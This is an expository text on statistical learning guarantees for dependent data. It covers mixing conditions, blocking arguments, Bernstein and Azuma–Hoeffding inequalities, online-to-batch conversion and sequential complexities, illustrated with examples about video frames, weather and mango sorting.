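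A sequence is alpha-mixing, beta-mixing or phi-mixing if the corresponding coefficient goes to zero as the gap grows. *High-dimensional variable clustering based on maxima of a weakly dependent random process* (2023) gives the ordering $\alpha(k)\le\beta(k)\le\varphi(k)$, so phi mixing is the strongest assumption and alpha mixing the weakest. Confusingly, "strong mixing" means alpha mixing, while the plural "strong mixing conditions" means the whole family (*Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*).

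For the town's weather, $\alpha(k)=0.8^k/4$, and $\beta(k)$ and $\varphi(k)$ both equal $0.8^k/2$. Knowing today's weather changes the probability of rain ten days from now by only about 5 percentage points.

Beta and phi come apart when a rare past has a long-lasting effect. Suppose each day's temperature, measured from its long-run average, is 0.8 times the previous day's plus fresh normally distributed noise. The beta coefficient falls exponentially. The phi coefficient never falls, because this model allows deviations of any size and a larger one takes longer to fade. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, note that phi mixing fails for every Markov chain whose time to forget its starting point has no upper limit. (In a Markov chain, the next state depends on the past only through the present one.)

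The photograph copied 10,000 times satisfies none of these conditions, since the first copy determines the last. Repeated flips of one coin, picked blindly from two different coins, don't satisfy them either. Mixing rules out cases where an average settles on the wrong value.

The losses of a fixed predictor mix at least as fast as the data, because applying a fixed function to each observation cannot increase any of the three coefficients. The losses may mix much faster if, for example, a detector is right or wrong almost at random on frames that look nearly alike.

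### Replacing dependent blocks with independent ones

Most error bounds for mixing data use an argument called blocking, which dates to Sergei Bernstein in 1927. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, used it to extend uniform convergence to beta-mixing and phi-mixing data. The version below is for a fixed predictor $f$ with losses between 0 and 1.

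1. Cut the $n$ observations into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of $a$ observations each, so that $n=2a\mu$.
2. Set the even-numbered blocks aside for now. Any two of the remaining odd-numbered blocks have at least $a$ observations between them.
3. Replace the odd blocks with independent copies. Each copy has the same distribution as the original block, so observations inside a block stay as dependent as they were. The replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. To see why, start with the last odd block. Given all the earlier ones, its distribution differs from its unconditional distribution by at most $\beta(a)$ on average, so making it independent costs at most $\beta(a)$. Repeating this for the other blocks, except the first, gives $\mu-1$ such costs.
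4. Average the losses within each block. The $\mu$ averages are i.i.d. and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them.
5. Do the same with the even blocks. The average over the whole sequence can miss by more than $\varepsilon$ only if the average over the odd or the even blocks does, so the two failure probabilities add up.

The result is

$$\Pr\left(R(f)-\hat R(f)>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2\mu\varepsilon^2}+2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

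Longer blocks make the second term smaller, but they leave fewer blocks, which makes the first term larger. When dependence fades slowly, no block length gives a good compromise. For classes of finite VC dimension, Yu proved that if the mixing coefficients fall slightly faster than $k^{-s}$, the largest gap between empirical and population risk shrinks like $n^{-s/(1+s)}$. With $s=1/2$, this rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the gap takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for independent data.

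Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, combined blocking with Rademacher complexity. For a stationary beta-mixing sequence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathfrak{R}_\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a),$$

provided $\delta'$ is positive. Here $\mathfrak{R}_\mu$ is the Rademacher complexity for $\mu$ independent observations. Compared with the i.i.d. bound, the number of blocks $\mu$ has replaced the number of observations $n$, and part of the permitted failure probability has gone to pay for the replacement.

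### One hour of video

Suppose a fixed camera films a steadily busy crossing for one hour at 30 frames a second. We run an object detector trained on other data on all 108,000 frames and score each frame as right or wrong. Suppose the beta coefficient at a gap of $k$ frames is $e^{-k/300}$, which falls by a factor of about 2.7 every ten seconds.

Blocks of 2,700 frames, or 90 seconds, give $\mu=20$ odd blocks and 20 even ones. The coefficient at that gap is $e^{-9}$, about 0.00012, so the replacement costs $2\times19\times0.00012\approx0.005$ of the permitted 0.05. This leaves $\delta'\approx0.045$, and the margin is

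$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.045)}{2\times20}}\approx0.31.$$

At 95% confidence, the detector's population risk is therefore at most 31 percentage points above its measured error. If the frames were independent, the margin would be about 0.4 points. Other block lengths hardly help:

| Frames per block | Odd blocks | Cost of the replacement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 30 | 0.144 | none, since the cost exceeds 0.05 |
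| 2,250 | 24 | 0.025 | 30 points |
| 2,700 | 20 | 0.005 | 31 points |
| 5,400 | 10 | below 0.000001 | 43 points |

The 31 points come from the inequality Mohri and Rostamizadeh use to derive their theorem. That inequality requires only the expected gap between the two risks, which is zero for a predictor fixed in advance. Their theorem as printed would give a somewhat larger number, because their definition of Rademacher complexity takes an absolute value, which makes the complexity term positive even for a class with only one predictor. For a detector with a 10% error rate and 20 blocks, that term would add about 11 points.

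### How much of the loss is real?

The margin grows partly because of the dependence and partly because of the method of proof. If the losses also have correlation $e^{-k/300}$ at gap $k$, the first formula in this section gives the hour of video an effective sample size of 180. Hoeffding's inequality for 180 independent losses gives a margin of 9 points. On this comparison, the dependence accounts for the increase from 0.4 to 9 points, and blocking adds the rest.

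Blocking is wasteful because it requires gaps long enough to make all the blocks almost independent at once. In the example this takes 90 seconds, although the coefficient falls by more than half in ten. At 95% confidence, even a cruder method does better. The covariance of two 0-or-1 losses at lag $k$ is the probability that both equal 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities of equaling 1. This difference is at most $\alpha(k)$, and therefore at most $\beta(k)$. Adding up these limits bounds the variance of the average, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin of 26 points. Blocking does better at higher confidence. At 99.9%, it still gives a margin of about 50 points here, while Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful margin.

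In the worst case, the full loss of sample size is real. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes this case as a sequence that repeats every data point $a$ times in a row. If the camera recorded each picture 2,700 times, the hour would contain 40 distinct pictures, and no analysis could get more than 40 observations out of it. A bound that uses only the independence of the blocks has to allow for this case, so a tighter bound needs some information about what happens inside a block.

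### Why Bernstein's inequality can do better than Hoeffding's

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the quantities being averaged. A block average can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the block holds 2,700 unrelated losses or one loss repeated 2,700 times, so the inequality gives the same margin in both cases. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is much smaller when the losses are unrelated.

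To keep the comparison simple, suppose the blocks of $a$ observations are exactly independent, so that none has to be set aside. Let $S$ be the sum over one block of the differences $R(f)-Z_i$. Ziemann and colleagues apply Bernstein's inequality to these sums. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{a}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4a\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

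If losses in the same block are uncorrelated, $\mathbb{E}[S^2]=a\sigma^2$, so the block length cancels from the first term, which is then the same as for $n$ independent losses. If the losses in a block are all identical, $\mathbb{E}[S^2]=a^2\sigma^2$, and the first term grows by a factor of $\sqrt a$. The second term always contains $a$, but it shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the first term's $1/\sqrt n$. Hoeffding's margin, $\sqrt{a\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, has a single term, which always contains $\sqrt a$.

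For a detector with an error rate of 10% and independent blocks of 2,700 frames, the two inequalities give these margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points:

| Losses within a block | Hoeffding, 1 hour | Bernstein, 1 hour | Hoeffding, 100 hours | Bernstein, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 19 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Correlation $e^{-k/300}$ at gap $k$ | 19 | 17 | 1.9 | 0.83 |
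| All identical | 19 | 26 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With one hour of video, the second term of Bernstein's inequality alone is 10 points, which removes most of the benefit. With 100 hours, it is only 0.1 points, and the margin depends mainly on the correlations actually present.

### Noise that the past cannot predict

The same idea is useful for fitting a model, at least with squared loss. Suppose $Y_i=f_\star(X_i)+W_i$, where $f_\star$ is the best predictor in the class and $W_i$ is noise. A fitting procedure can wrongly select another predictor $f$ if the noise happens to correlate with the difference $g=f-f_\star$ in the sample, so the risk of this error depends on how much the sum of the products $W_i\,g(X_i)$ varies.

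If the noise is a martingale difference, its expected value is zero given everything up to and including $X_i$. For an earlier time $i$ and a later time $j$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_i\,g(X_i)\,W_j\,g(X_j)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[W_i\,g(X_i)\,g(X_j)\,\mathbb{E}[W_j\mid\text{past},X_j]\right]=0.$$

The products are uncorrelated however strongly the inputs depend on one another, so the variance of their sum is the same as if they were independent. Ziemann and colleagues trace this approach to Simchowitz and colleagues, who used it in 2018 for linear dynamical systems, and to Ziemann and Tu, who extended it in 2022 to much more general classes of predictors. For linear systems, it works even when the data do not mix at all. Many bounds that allow each observation to depend on all earlier ones also use martingale differences.

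A single series can have very different effective sample sizes for different quantities, and strong dependence can even make some quantities easier to estimate. Suppose a series follows $X_{t+1}=\theta X_t+W_{t+1}$ with $\theta=0.99$ and independent noise. For estimating the mean, 10,000 values are worth about 50 independent ones. But the standard error of the usual least-squares estimate of $\theta$ is about $\sqrt{(1-\theta^2)/n}=0.0014$, compared with 0.01 if $\theta$ were zero and the values independent. For the same noise, the dependent series moves further from its mean, and these larger values make $\theta$ easier to estimate.

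The martingale argument requires the class to contain the true conditional mean of $Y_i$ given the whole past. Suppose someone fits a straight line to a curved relation between temperature and electricity use. The line is too low on hot days, and hot days come in runs, so the errors have the same sign for several days in a row. The errors are then predictable from the past, so the argument fails.

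### Squared loss without a correct model

The 2024 result of Ziemann and colleagues does not require the class to contain the true conditional mean. It applies to stationary beta-mixing data, squared loss and the predictor $\hat f$ with the smallest empirical risk. For a class with $d$ parameters, once the sequence is long enough, the leading part of the bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[(\hat f(X)-f_\star(X))^2\right]\le c\,V\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

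where $X$ is a fresh input, $c$ is a constant and $V$ measures how much the noise can line up with small departures from $f_\star$. The mixing coefficients do not appear in this term. They affect only smaller added terms and the length of the burn-in, which is the number of observations needed before the bound applies. If the errors of the best straight line really do persist for days, then $V$ is large and the bound reflects it. In the worst case $V$ grows in proportion to the block length, and the loss of sample size returns.

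The proof requires Bernstein's inequality to hold for all predictors in the class at once. The inequality's first term depends on the typical value of $g=f-f_\star$, and its second depends on the largest value. As the fitted predictor approaches the best one, the typical value shrinks, but a tall, narrow spike could keep the largest value high. Ziemann and colleagues therefore require that functions with a small typical value have no very large extremes. They verify this condition for several kinds of class, including bounded smooth functions and finite classes. The class must also be convex (a weighted average of two predictors in it is also in it) or contain the true mean given the current input.

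The burn-in can be very long. In the corollary for linear regression with bounded martingale noise, it grows with the square of the block length. For ten parameters and blocks of 2,700 frames, with the unspecified constants set to 1, it comes to about 95 million frames, or 880 hours of video. The result shows that slow mixing need not slow learning in the long run, but it doesn't help much with a single hour of video.

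### Many short recordings instead of one long one

A simpler way to get more independent observations is to start new recordings. Suppose the developer replaces the continuous hour with 400 nine-second clips, each from an independently chosen time, for the same total of 108,000 frames. If each clip counts as one observation, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6 points instead of 31, with no assumption about mixing. The clips can also come from different crossings, which the single camera couldn't cover.

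Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study this setting for model fitting in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*. They call each recording a trajectory and note that the training data of large language models and robots look more like many trajectories than one, and that human dialogue and walking gaits are interesting because they don't mix.

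Counting each of $N$ independent trajectories of length $T$ as one observation gives an effective sample size of $N$. If each trajectory mixes within about $\kappa$ steps, older results raise this to $NT/\kappa$. For maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, Shekhtman and colleagues prove bounds that scale with the full $NT$. They first treat whole trajectories as i.i.d. observations and show that the fitted distribution over trajectories is close to the true one, with an error that shrinks like $1/N$. They then convert this into a bound on the parameter error. Near the true parameters, a small change in the parameters alters the distribution of a long trajectory more than that of a short one, usually in proportion to $T$, so the same error in the distribution implies a squared parameter error that is smaller by a factor of $T$.

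This requires that the true distribution belong to the model and that longer trajectories keep adding information about every parameter. To see how the second condition can fail, suppose a bag contains some coins that land heads 90% of the time and others that do so 10% of the time, and we want to know the share of each kind. After a few dozen flips of one coin, we know which kind it is, and a thousand more flips add almost nothing. The effective sample size is therefore the number of coins we draw. The recordings of 31 children are similar if we want to know how homes differ.

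### Nobody knows the mixing coefficients

The margin for the crossing depended on the assumption that the beta coefficient falls by a factor of 2.7 every ten seconds. If that drop takes one second instead, the best margin from blocking is about 11 points, and if it takes 100 seconds, the best margin is about 81 points, which is nearly useless. A user who assumes ten seconds when the truth is 100 will report a margin that the theorem doesn't support, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

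Researchers have recently tried to replace these assumed quantities with measured ones, though whether a single sequence can verify mixing even in principle is a separate question. Karagulyan and Alquier did this for Markov chains with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds apply to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$, which may depend on the data. They charge for the distance of $\rho$ from a distribution $\pi$ chosen in advance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tuning number $\lambda$ below $n/10$, also fixed in advance, their bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$,

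$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[R(f)]\le\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[\hat R(f)]+\frac{2\lambda\left(1+\frac{1}{n\gamma}\right)}{n-10\lambda}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\gamma}.$$

The number $\gamma$, called the pseudo-spectral gap, measures how fast the chain's dependence on its past fades. It is 0.36 for the town's weather and close to 0 for a chain whose dependence fades slowly. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the effective sample size is roughly $n\gamma$.

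When the chain has finitely many states, Karagulyan and Alquier estimate $\gamma$ from the observed transitions and put the estimate into the bound. In their simulations, the bound was essentially as tight as with the true value. But the probability that the estimate is far off depends on the true $\gamma$ and on how often the chain visits its rarest state. A short record may completely miss a state that the chain seldom enters but stays in for a long time. The method fails without strong further assumptions when there are infinitely many states, as in their example of an autoregressive process, like the one for daily temperature.

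Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, instead estimate the variance in Bernstein's inequality. For a stationary sequence of losses between 0 and 1, their margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a\hat V}{n}\left(1+2\ln\frac{4}{\delta'}\right)}+\frac{22a}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta'},$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the block averages and $\delta'$ is the same as in the bound of Mohri and Rostamizadeh. The user no longer has to guess the correlations inside a block, but still has to assume a value for $\beta(a)$, which enters through $\delta'$. For the hour of video and blocks of 2,700 frames, the second term alone is about 2.5. Since a loss can't exceed 1, the bound is empty. The inequality also covers vectors with infinitely many components, and for a single error rate its constants are large.

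### Cycles that start afresh

Banerjee and Alquier's *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (October 2026) gives a method that doesn't use mixing coefficients. A regenerative process restarts at certain moments, independently of its past. These moments divide the sequence into independent cycles of random length, and the observations within a cycle can depend on one another in any way.

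In one example, a customer joins a queue with probability $p<1/2$ in each time slot, and serving a customer takes two slots. The queue's length is not a Markov chain, because a length of one could mean that the customer's service has already begun or that it hasn't. But whenever the queue is empty, its future depends only on new arrivals, so a new cycle begins. In a Markov chain with countably many states, every return to a chosen state can mark a new cycle.

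Write $\Delta_j$ for the length of cycle $j$. Banerjee and Alquier compute the empirical risk over the completed cycles, which have total length $D$. They choose a length $u$ in advance and treat longer cycles separately. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{3\sqrt{H\ln(J/\delta)}+2u\left[\ln(J/\delta)+1\right]+T_u+M\,b(u)}{D}.$$

Here $H$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the completed cycles no longer than $u$, $T_u$ is the total length of the longer ones, $M$ is the number of completed cycles plus one, and $J$ is a known number that grows only with the logarithm of $n/u$. The user can compute all of these from the observed cycles. The exception is

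$$b(u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta>u\}\right],$$

the average contribution of cycles longer than $u$. It remains unobservable because the longest cycles may not have occurred yet.

With $p=0.4$ and a million slots, the average cycle lasts three slots, but the average squared length is 63 because busy periods are sometimes very long. If $u=500$ and no completed cycle is longer than that, the bound at 95% confidence is about 5 percentage points, of which the unobservable term contributes at most 0.7. We can work this out only because knowing $p$ lets us bound how often very long cycles occur.

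If the probability of a long cycle falls exponentially with its length $t$, and $u$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, the unobservable term shrinks like $(\ln n)/n$ and soon becomes negligible beside the main term, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the probability falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the unobservable term can be as large as the main one. This term is the same for every predictor, so a learner can ignore it when choosing between predictors but not when certifying the chosen predictor's error.

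Banerjee and Alquier also prove that the best achievable error is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the mean cycle length. To show that no estimator can do better in general, they again use the worst case of repeated data, with cycles of exactly $m$ observations that all have the same label, so the $n$ observations contain only about $n/m$ coin flips. The matching upper bound requires that long cycles are not too much longer than average, and its constant grows as they get longer. In the queue, the mean squared cycle length is seven times the square of the mean, so $n/m$ alone would overstate how informative the data are.

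The method requires identifying when each cycle begins. This is easy for a queue that empties, but an hour of video of a busy crossing may contain no moment when the process starts afresh.

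## What can be guaranteed when each observation may depend on all earlier ones?

If a learner predicts each item before seeing its answer, its running error rate is close to the average risk it faced on those items, no matter how each observation depends on the earlier ones. This guarantee doesn't require the process to mix or to restart independently of its past. Without further assumptions, it doesn't cover the learner's risk on future data.

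### Predicting first and learning afterwards

Suppose the mango app receives its mangoes one at a time. It predicts whether a mango is good, then learns the answer, and updates itself before the next one arrives. Each mango therefore serves first as a test point and then as a training point, which statisticians call prequential evaluation. Let $f_{t-1}$ be the predictor the app has after $t-1$ mangoes. Its loss on the next mango, and the expected value of that loss given the past, are

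$$Z_t=\ell(f_{t-1}(X_t),Y_t),\qquad R_t=\mathbb{E}\left[Z_t\mid\text{everything seen before step }t\right].$$

$R_t$ is defined as the expected value of the loss $Z_t$ given the past, so the difference $D_t=R_t-Z_t$ has expected value zero given the past and is therefore a martingale difference. This remains true if the next mango depends on all the earlier ones, or if a seller picks it after studying the app's previous answers.

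In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, independence allowed us to split the mean of a product into a product of means. Here we can remove one factor at a time, starting with the last:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n}e^{\lambda D_t}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}e^{\lambda D_t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda D_n}\mid\text{past}\right]\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}e^{\lambda D_t}\right].$$

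The inner expectation is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for the same reason as before: the loss lies between 0 and 1, and $D_n$ has mean zero given the past. Removing the other factors in the same way gives $e^{n\lambda^2/8}$, and the rest of the proof doesn't change. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n R_t-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n Z_t\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

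With 10,000 mangoes and 95% confidence, the margin is again 1.4 percentage points. Many texts, including Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), use only the fact that $D_t$ lies between −1 and 1, which doubles the margin.

The union bound also works here. If a team fixes 100 learning procedures in advance and runs them all on the same sequence, the margin for all 100 at once is 2.0 points, the same as with independent data.

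### What the running score estimates

The inequality bounds the average of $R_1,\dots,R_n$, the risks of $n$ successive predictors, each evaluated under the conditions at its own step. This average can therefore differ greatly from the risk of the final predictor on new data.

Suppose the app receives the same photograph 10,000 times. If it memorises the answer, it makes at most one mistake. Its average conditional risk is also almost zero, because every photograph after the first is predictable. The inequality holds, but the score contains almost no information about how the app would do on other mangoes.

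In the town where each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, a forecaster who always predicts rain has a conditional risk of 0.1 after a rainy day and 0.9 after a sunny one. Over a year, the inequality puts the forecaster's error rate within 7.1 points of the average conditional risk at 95% confidence, and the dependence does not widen this margin. But the dependence does affect the average itself, which varies with the number of rainy days that year. The forecaster's long-run error rate is 50%, and the rate for a single year has a standard error of about 8 points, because a year of this weather is equivalent to only 41 independent days for estimating this rate.

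### From a sequence of predictors to a single one

The guarantee is much stronger if the data are i.i.d. The next mango is then independent of everything used to build $f_{t-1}$, so $R_t$ equals the population risk $R(f_{t-1})$, and the running score estimates the average population risk of the predictors. In *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004) used this fact to turn the whole run into one predictor with a guarantee, which is called online-to-batch conversion.

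If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared loss is, we can average the predictions of $f_0,\dots,f_{n-1}$. The loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the separate losses, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the averaged predictor $\bar f$ satisfies

$$R(\bar f)\le\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n Z_t+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the 0-or-1 loss, which isn't convex, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues select one predictor from the run. They score each predictor on the examples that came after it and add a penalty that is larger when fewer examples remain. Another option is a majority vote, which can be wrong only when at least half of the predictors are wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average risk.

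For 10,000 examples, the margin in the formula is 2.4 points at 95% confidence, however large the class of predictors. The margin was 16 points in the uniform convergence bound for straight lines. But the running score includes the app's early mistakes, from when it had seen few mangoes, so it is usually higher than the final predictor's training error.

Researchers in online learning measure the effect of these early mistakes by the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in the class on the same sequence. For many algorithms, the regret provably grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ on any sequence. Orabona shows that, with i.i.d. data and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average risk of the successive predictors exceeds the best risk in the class by at most the regret divided by $n$, plus $2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$.

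### Why the conversion fails for dependent data

Suppose a forecaster in the town has only two predictors, "always rain" and "always sun", and each day uses the one that was right the day before. This forecaster is wrong on about 10% of days. Each fixed predictor is wrong about half the time, so over a year the forecaster typically makes more than 100 fewer mistakes than the better of the two, and the regret is far below zero. This advantage comes from switching, so it is lost if we take either predictor from the run and use it alone on a day next month. That predictor will be wrong with probability very close to 50%.

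*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives a more extreme example, in which the expected regret goes to minus infinity even though every fixed predictor has the same expected loss. Therefore, low regret alone can't guarantee low risk when the data are dependent.

They repair the conversion with two assumptions. The first is that the data mix, so an observation $\tau$ steps ahead is almost a fresh draw from the long-run distribution. The current predictor's loss on that observation is then a nearly unbiased estimate of its long-run risk. The second is that the learner is stable, meaning that its predictor changes little from one step to the next, which rules out the forecaster who switches between "always rain" and "always sun". The current predictor's loss on the later observation is then close to the loss the learner incurs at that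 step. If the mixing coefficients fall exponentially and the loss is convex and changes smoothly enough, the risk of the averaged predictor exceeds the best risk by an amount of order $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$.

### A game with delayed feedback

*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) removes the stability assumption and covers any fitting procedure, including those that process all the data at once. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees that hold with high probability. The proof uses an imaginary player in a prediction game on the same data.

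In round $t$, the player picks a probability distribution $Q_t$ over predictors. The cost of a predictor $f$ is $c_t(f)=\ell(f(X_t),Y_t)-R(f)$, its loss in that round minus its population risk. Write $c_t(Q)$ for the average cost of a predictor drawn from $Q$, and let $P$ be the distribution of the predictor that the fitting procedure returns after seeing all the data. The generalisation gap of the procedure is minus its average cost, which splits into two parts:

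$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n c_t(P)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\left[c_t(Q_t)-c_t(P)\right]-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n c_t(Q_t).$$

The first part is the player's regret against $P$, divided by $n$. With i.i.d. data, the second part is an average of martingale differences, because the player picks $Q_t$ before seeing the observation in round $t$. With dependent data, earlier observations help predict the next one, so the expected cost of $Q_t$ given the past may not be zero.

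Abélès and colleagues therefore make the player wait. With a delay of $d$, the player chooses $Q_t$ using only the data up to round $t-d$. They assume that for every predictor, the population risk exceeds the expected loss in round $t$, given those older data, by at most a small number $\phi_d$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{generalisation gap}\le\frac{\text{regret with delay }d}{n}+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

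A longer delay makes $\phi_d$ smaller but increases the other two terms. We can bound the regret by letting $d$ copies of the player take turns, so that each copy plays only every $d$-th round. If a player's regret without delay is of order $\sqrt n$ over $n$ rounds, the copies together have regret of order $d\sqrt{n/d}=\sqrt{dn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same order as for $n/d$ independent observations. The game is used only in the proof, so it doesn't matter that the player needs to know the population risk.

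Suppose $\phi_d=e^{-d/300}$ for the hour of video with 108,000 frames. If the detector is fixed in advance, the player can pick it in every round, so the regret is zero. With a delay of 1,000 frames, the bound is about 27 points, slightly less than the 30 points from blocking.

The assumption about $\phi_d$ must hold after every possible past, as in phi-mixing, but it concerns only expected losses. If the dependence affects the loss only slightly, $\phi_d$ is small even when the data mix slowly. The user still has to know or assume the value of $\phi_d$.

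### Choosing a predictor after seeing the whole sequence

We don't need a mixing assumption if we consider only conditional risks. For a fixed predictor $f$, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality compares its average loss with its average conditional risk on the same sequence. A fitting procedure chooses its predictor after seeing the sequence, so the bound must hold for every predictor in the class simultaneously.

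With i.i.d. data, the proof of uniform convergence compares the sample with a ghost sample and swaps points between them. With dependent data, swapping one observation could change all later ones. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013) solve this problem in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* by replacing the list of observations with a binary tree of possible observations.

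Each point where the tree branches carries one observation. We start at the top, read the observation there, and flip a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right. The next observation depends on which way we went, so after $t-1$ flips we reach one of $2^{t-1}$ possible observations. Write $\sigma_t=\pm1$ for the flips and $z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})$ for the observation reached at step $t$. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class $F$ is

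$$\mathfrak{R}^{\text{seq}}_n(F)=\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,f\big(z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\right],$$

where $f(z)$ now stands for the loss of a predictor on observation $z$ and the outer supremum is over all trees of depth $n$. As with ordinary Rademacher complexity, this measures how well the class can fit random signs. The difference is that the next observation may depend on the signs so far. If every observation on the same level of the tree is identical, the coin flips no longer affect the data, and we are back to the ordinary version for a fixed list of points.

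Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the expected value of the largest gap over the class, average conditional risk minus average loss, is at most twice this complexity. For the worst process it is also at least about half of it. Their theorem on uniform martingale laws of large numbers states that, for functions with values between −1 and 1, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The largest gap over the class goes to zero as the sequence grows, uniformly over all processes, whatever the dependence.
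2. The sequential Rademacher complexity goes to zero.
3. A measure of the class's size called the sequential fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

For yes-or-no predictors, the third condition reduces to a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is defined using complete binary trees with a point at each node, where one branch means "yes" and the other "no". It is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from top to bottom matches the answers of some predictor in the class. The VC dimension is defined the same way, except that all nodes at the same depth must hold the same point, so it is never larger.

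### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the app judges mangoes by softness alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a mango good if its softness is above some threshold $\theta$. The class of these threshold rules has VC dimension one, because they can label a single mango either way but can't call the softer of two mangoes bad and the firmer one good. Learning a threshold from independent data is therefore easy.

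Suppose now that a hostile seller chooses the mangoes and decides which are good. The seller starts with a mango of softness 0.5. If the app calls it good, the seller declares it bad, which means the threshold is at least 0.5, and next shows a mango of softness 0.75. If the app calls the first mango bad, the seller declares it good and next shows one of softness 0.25. Each answer halves the interval of possible thresholds, and the seller picks the next mango from the middle of the remaining interval. After 20 mangoes, the app has been wrong 20 times, even though any threshold inside the remaining interval, which is less than a millionth wide, would have classified all 20 correctly.

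The same bisection can prevent uniform convergence even when no adversary chooses the labels. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each mango is good, and the next mango again comes from the middle of the remaining interval. Given the past, every fixed threshold has a 50% chance of being wrong on the next mango, so its average conditional risk is 50%. But after $n$ mangoes some threshold fits all the labels, so its average loss is zero, and the 50-point gap does not shrink as $n$ grows. If 10,000 mangoes had the same coin-flip labels but independently drawn softness, the best threshold would be wrong on about 49% of them. Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, use a similar random bisection to show that a finite VC dimension is not enough for uniform convergence with dependent observations.

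The Littlestone dimension of the thresholds is infinite because bisection can go on forever. Littlestone showed that when some predictor in a class is always right, a suitable learner makes at most as many mistakes as the class's Littlestone dimension, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

Rakhlin and Sridharan attribute the difficulty partly to the infinite precision of the observations. If the scale records only 1,000 levels of softness, there are 1,001 possible thresholds. A learner that predicts by majority vote among the thresholds not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes. Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual slope also restores uniform convergence. For many classes, including many linear ones, the sequential complexity is of the same order as the ordinary one, so allowing arbitrary dependence weakens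 the guarantees only slightly.

### When the learner chooses its own data

This theory allows the dependence that arises when a learner selects its own examples, as in active learning, where each query depends on all the earlier answers. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) states an online-to-batch lemma for a similar case in reinforcement learning, where each input is drawn from a distribution that depends on the earlier inputs and answers. The bound then applies to the learner's average risk on the inputs it selected.

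Glimpses fit this description too. Suppose a model takes six glimpses of each of 10,000 images and, before each one, predicts whether the patch will contain part of the object. Its average conditional risk is the average risk on the patches it chose to look at, given what it had already seen. The margin on this risk is 0.55 points, because all 60,000 predictions count. The same margin was not valid for the model's error on whole images, which is a different target.

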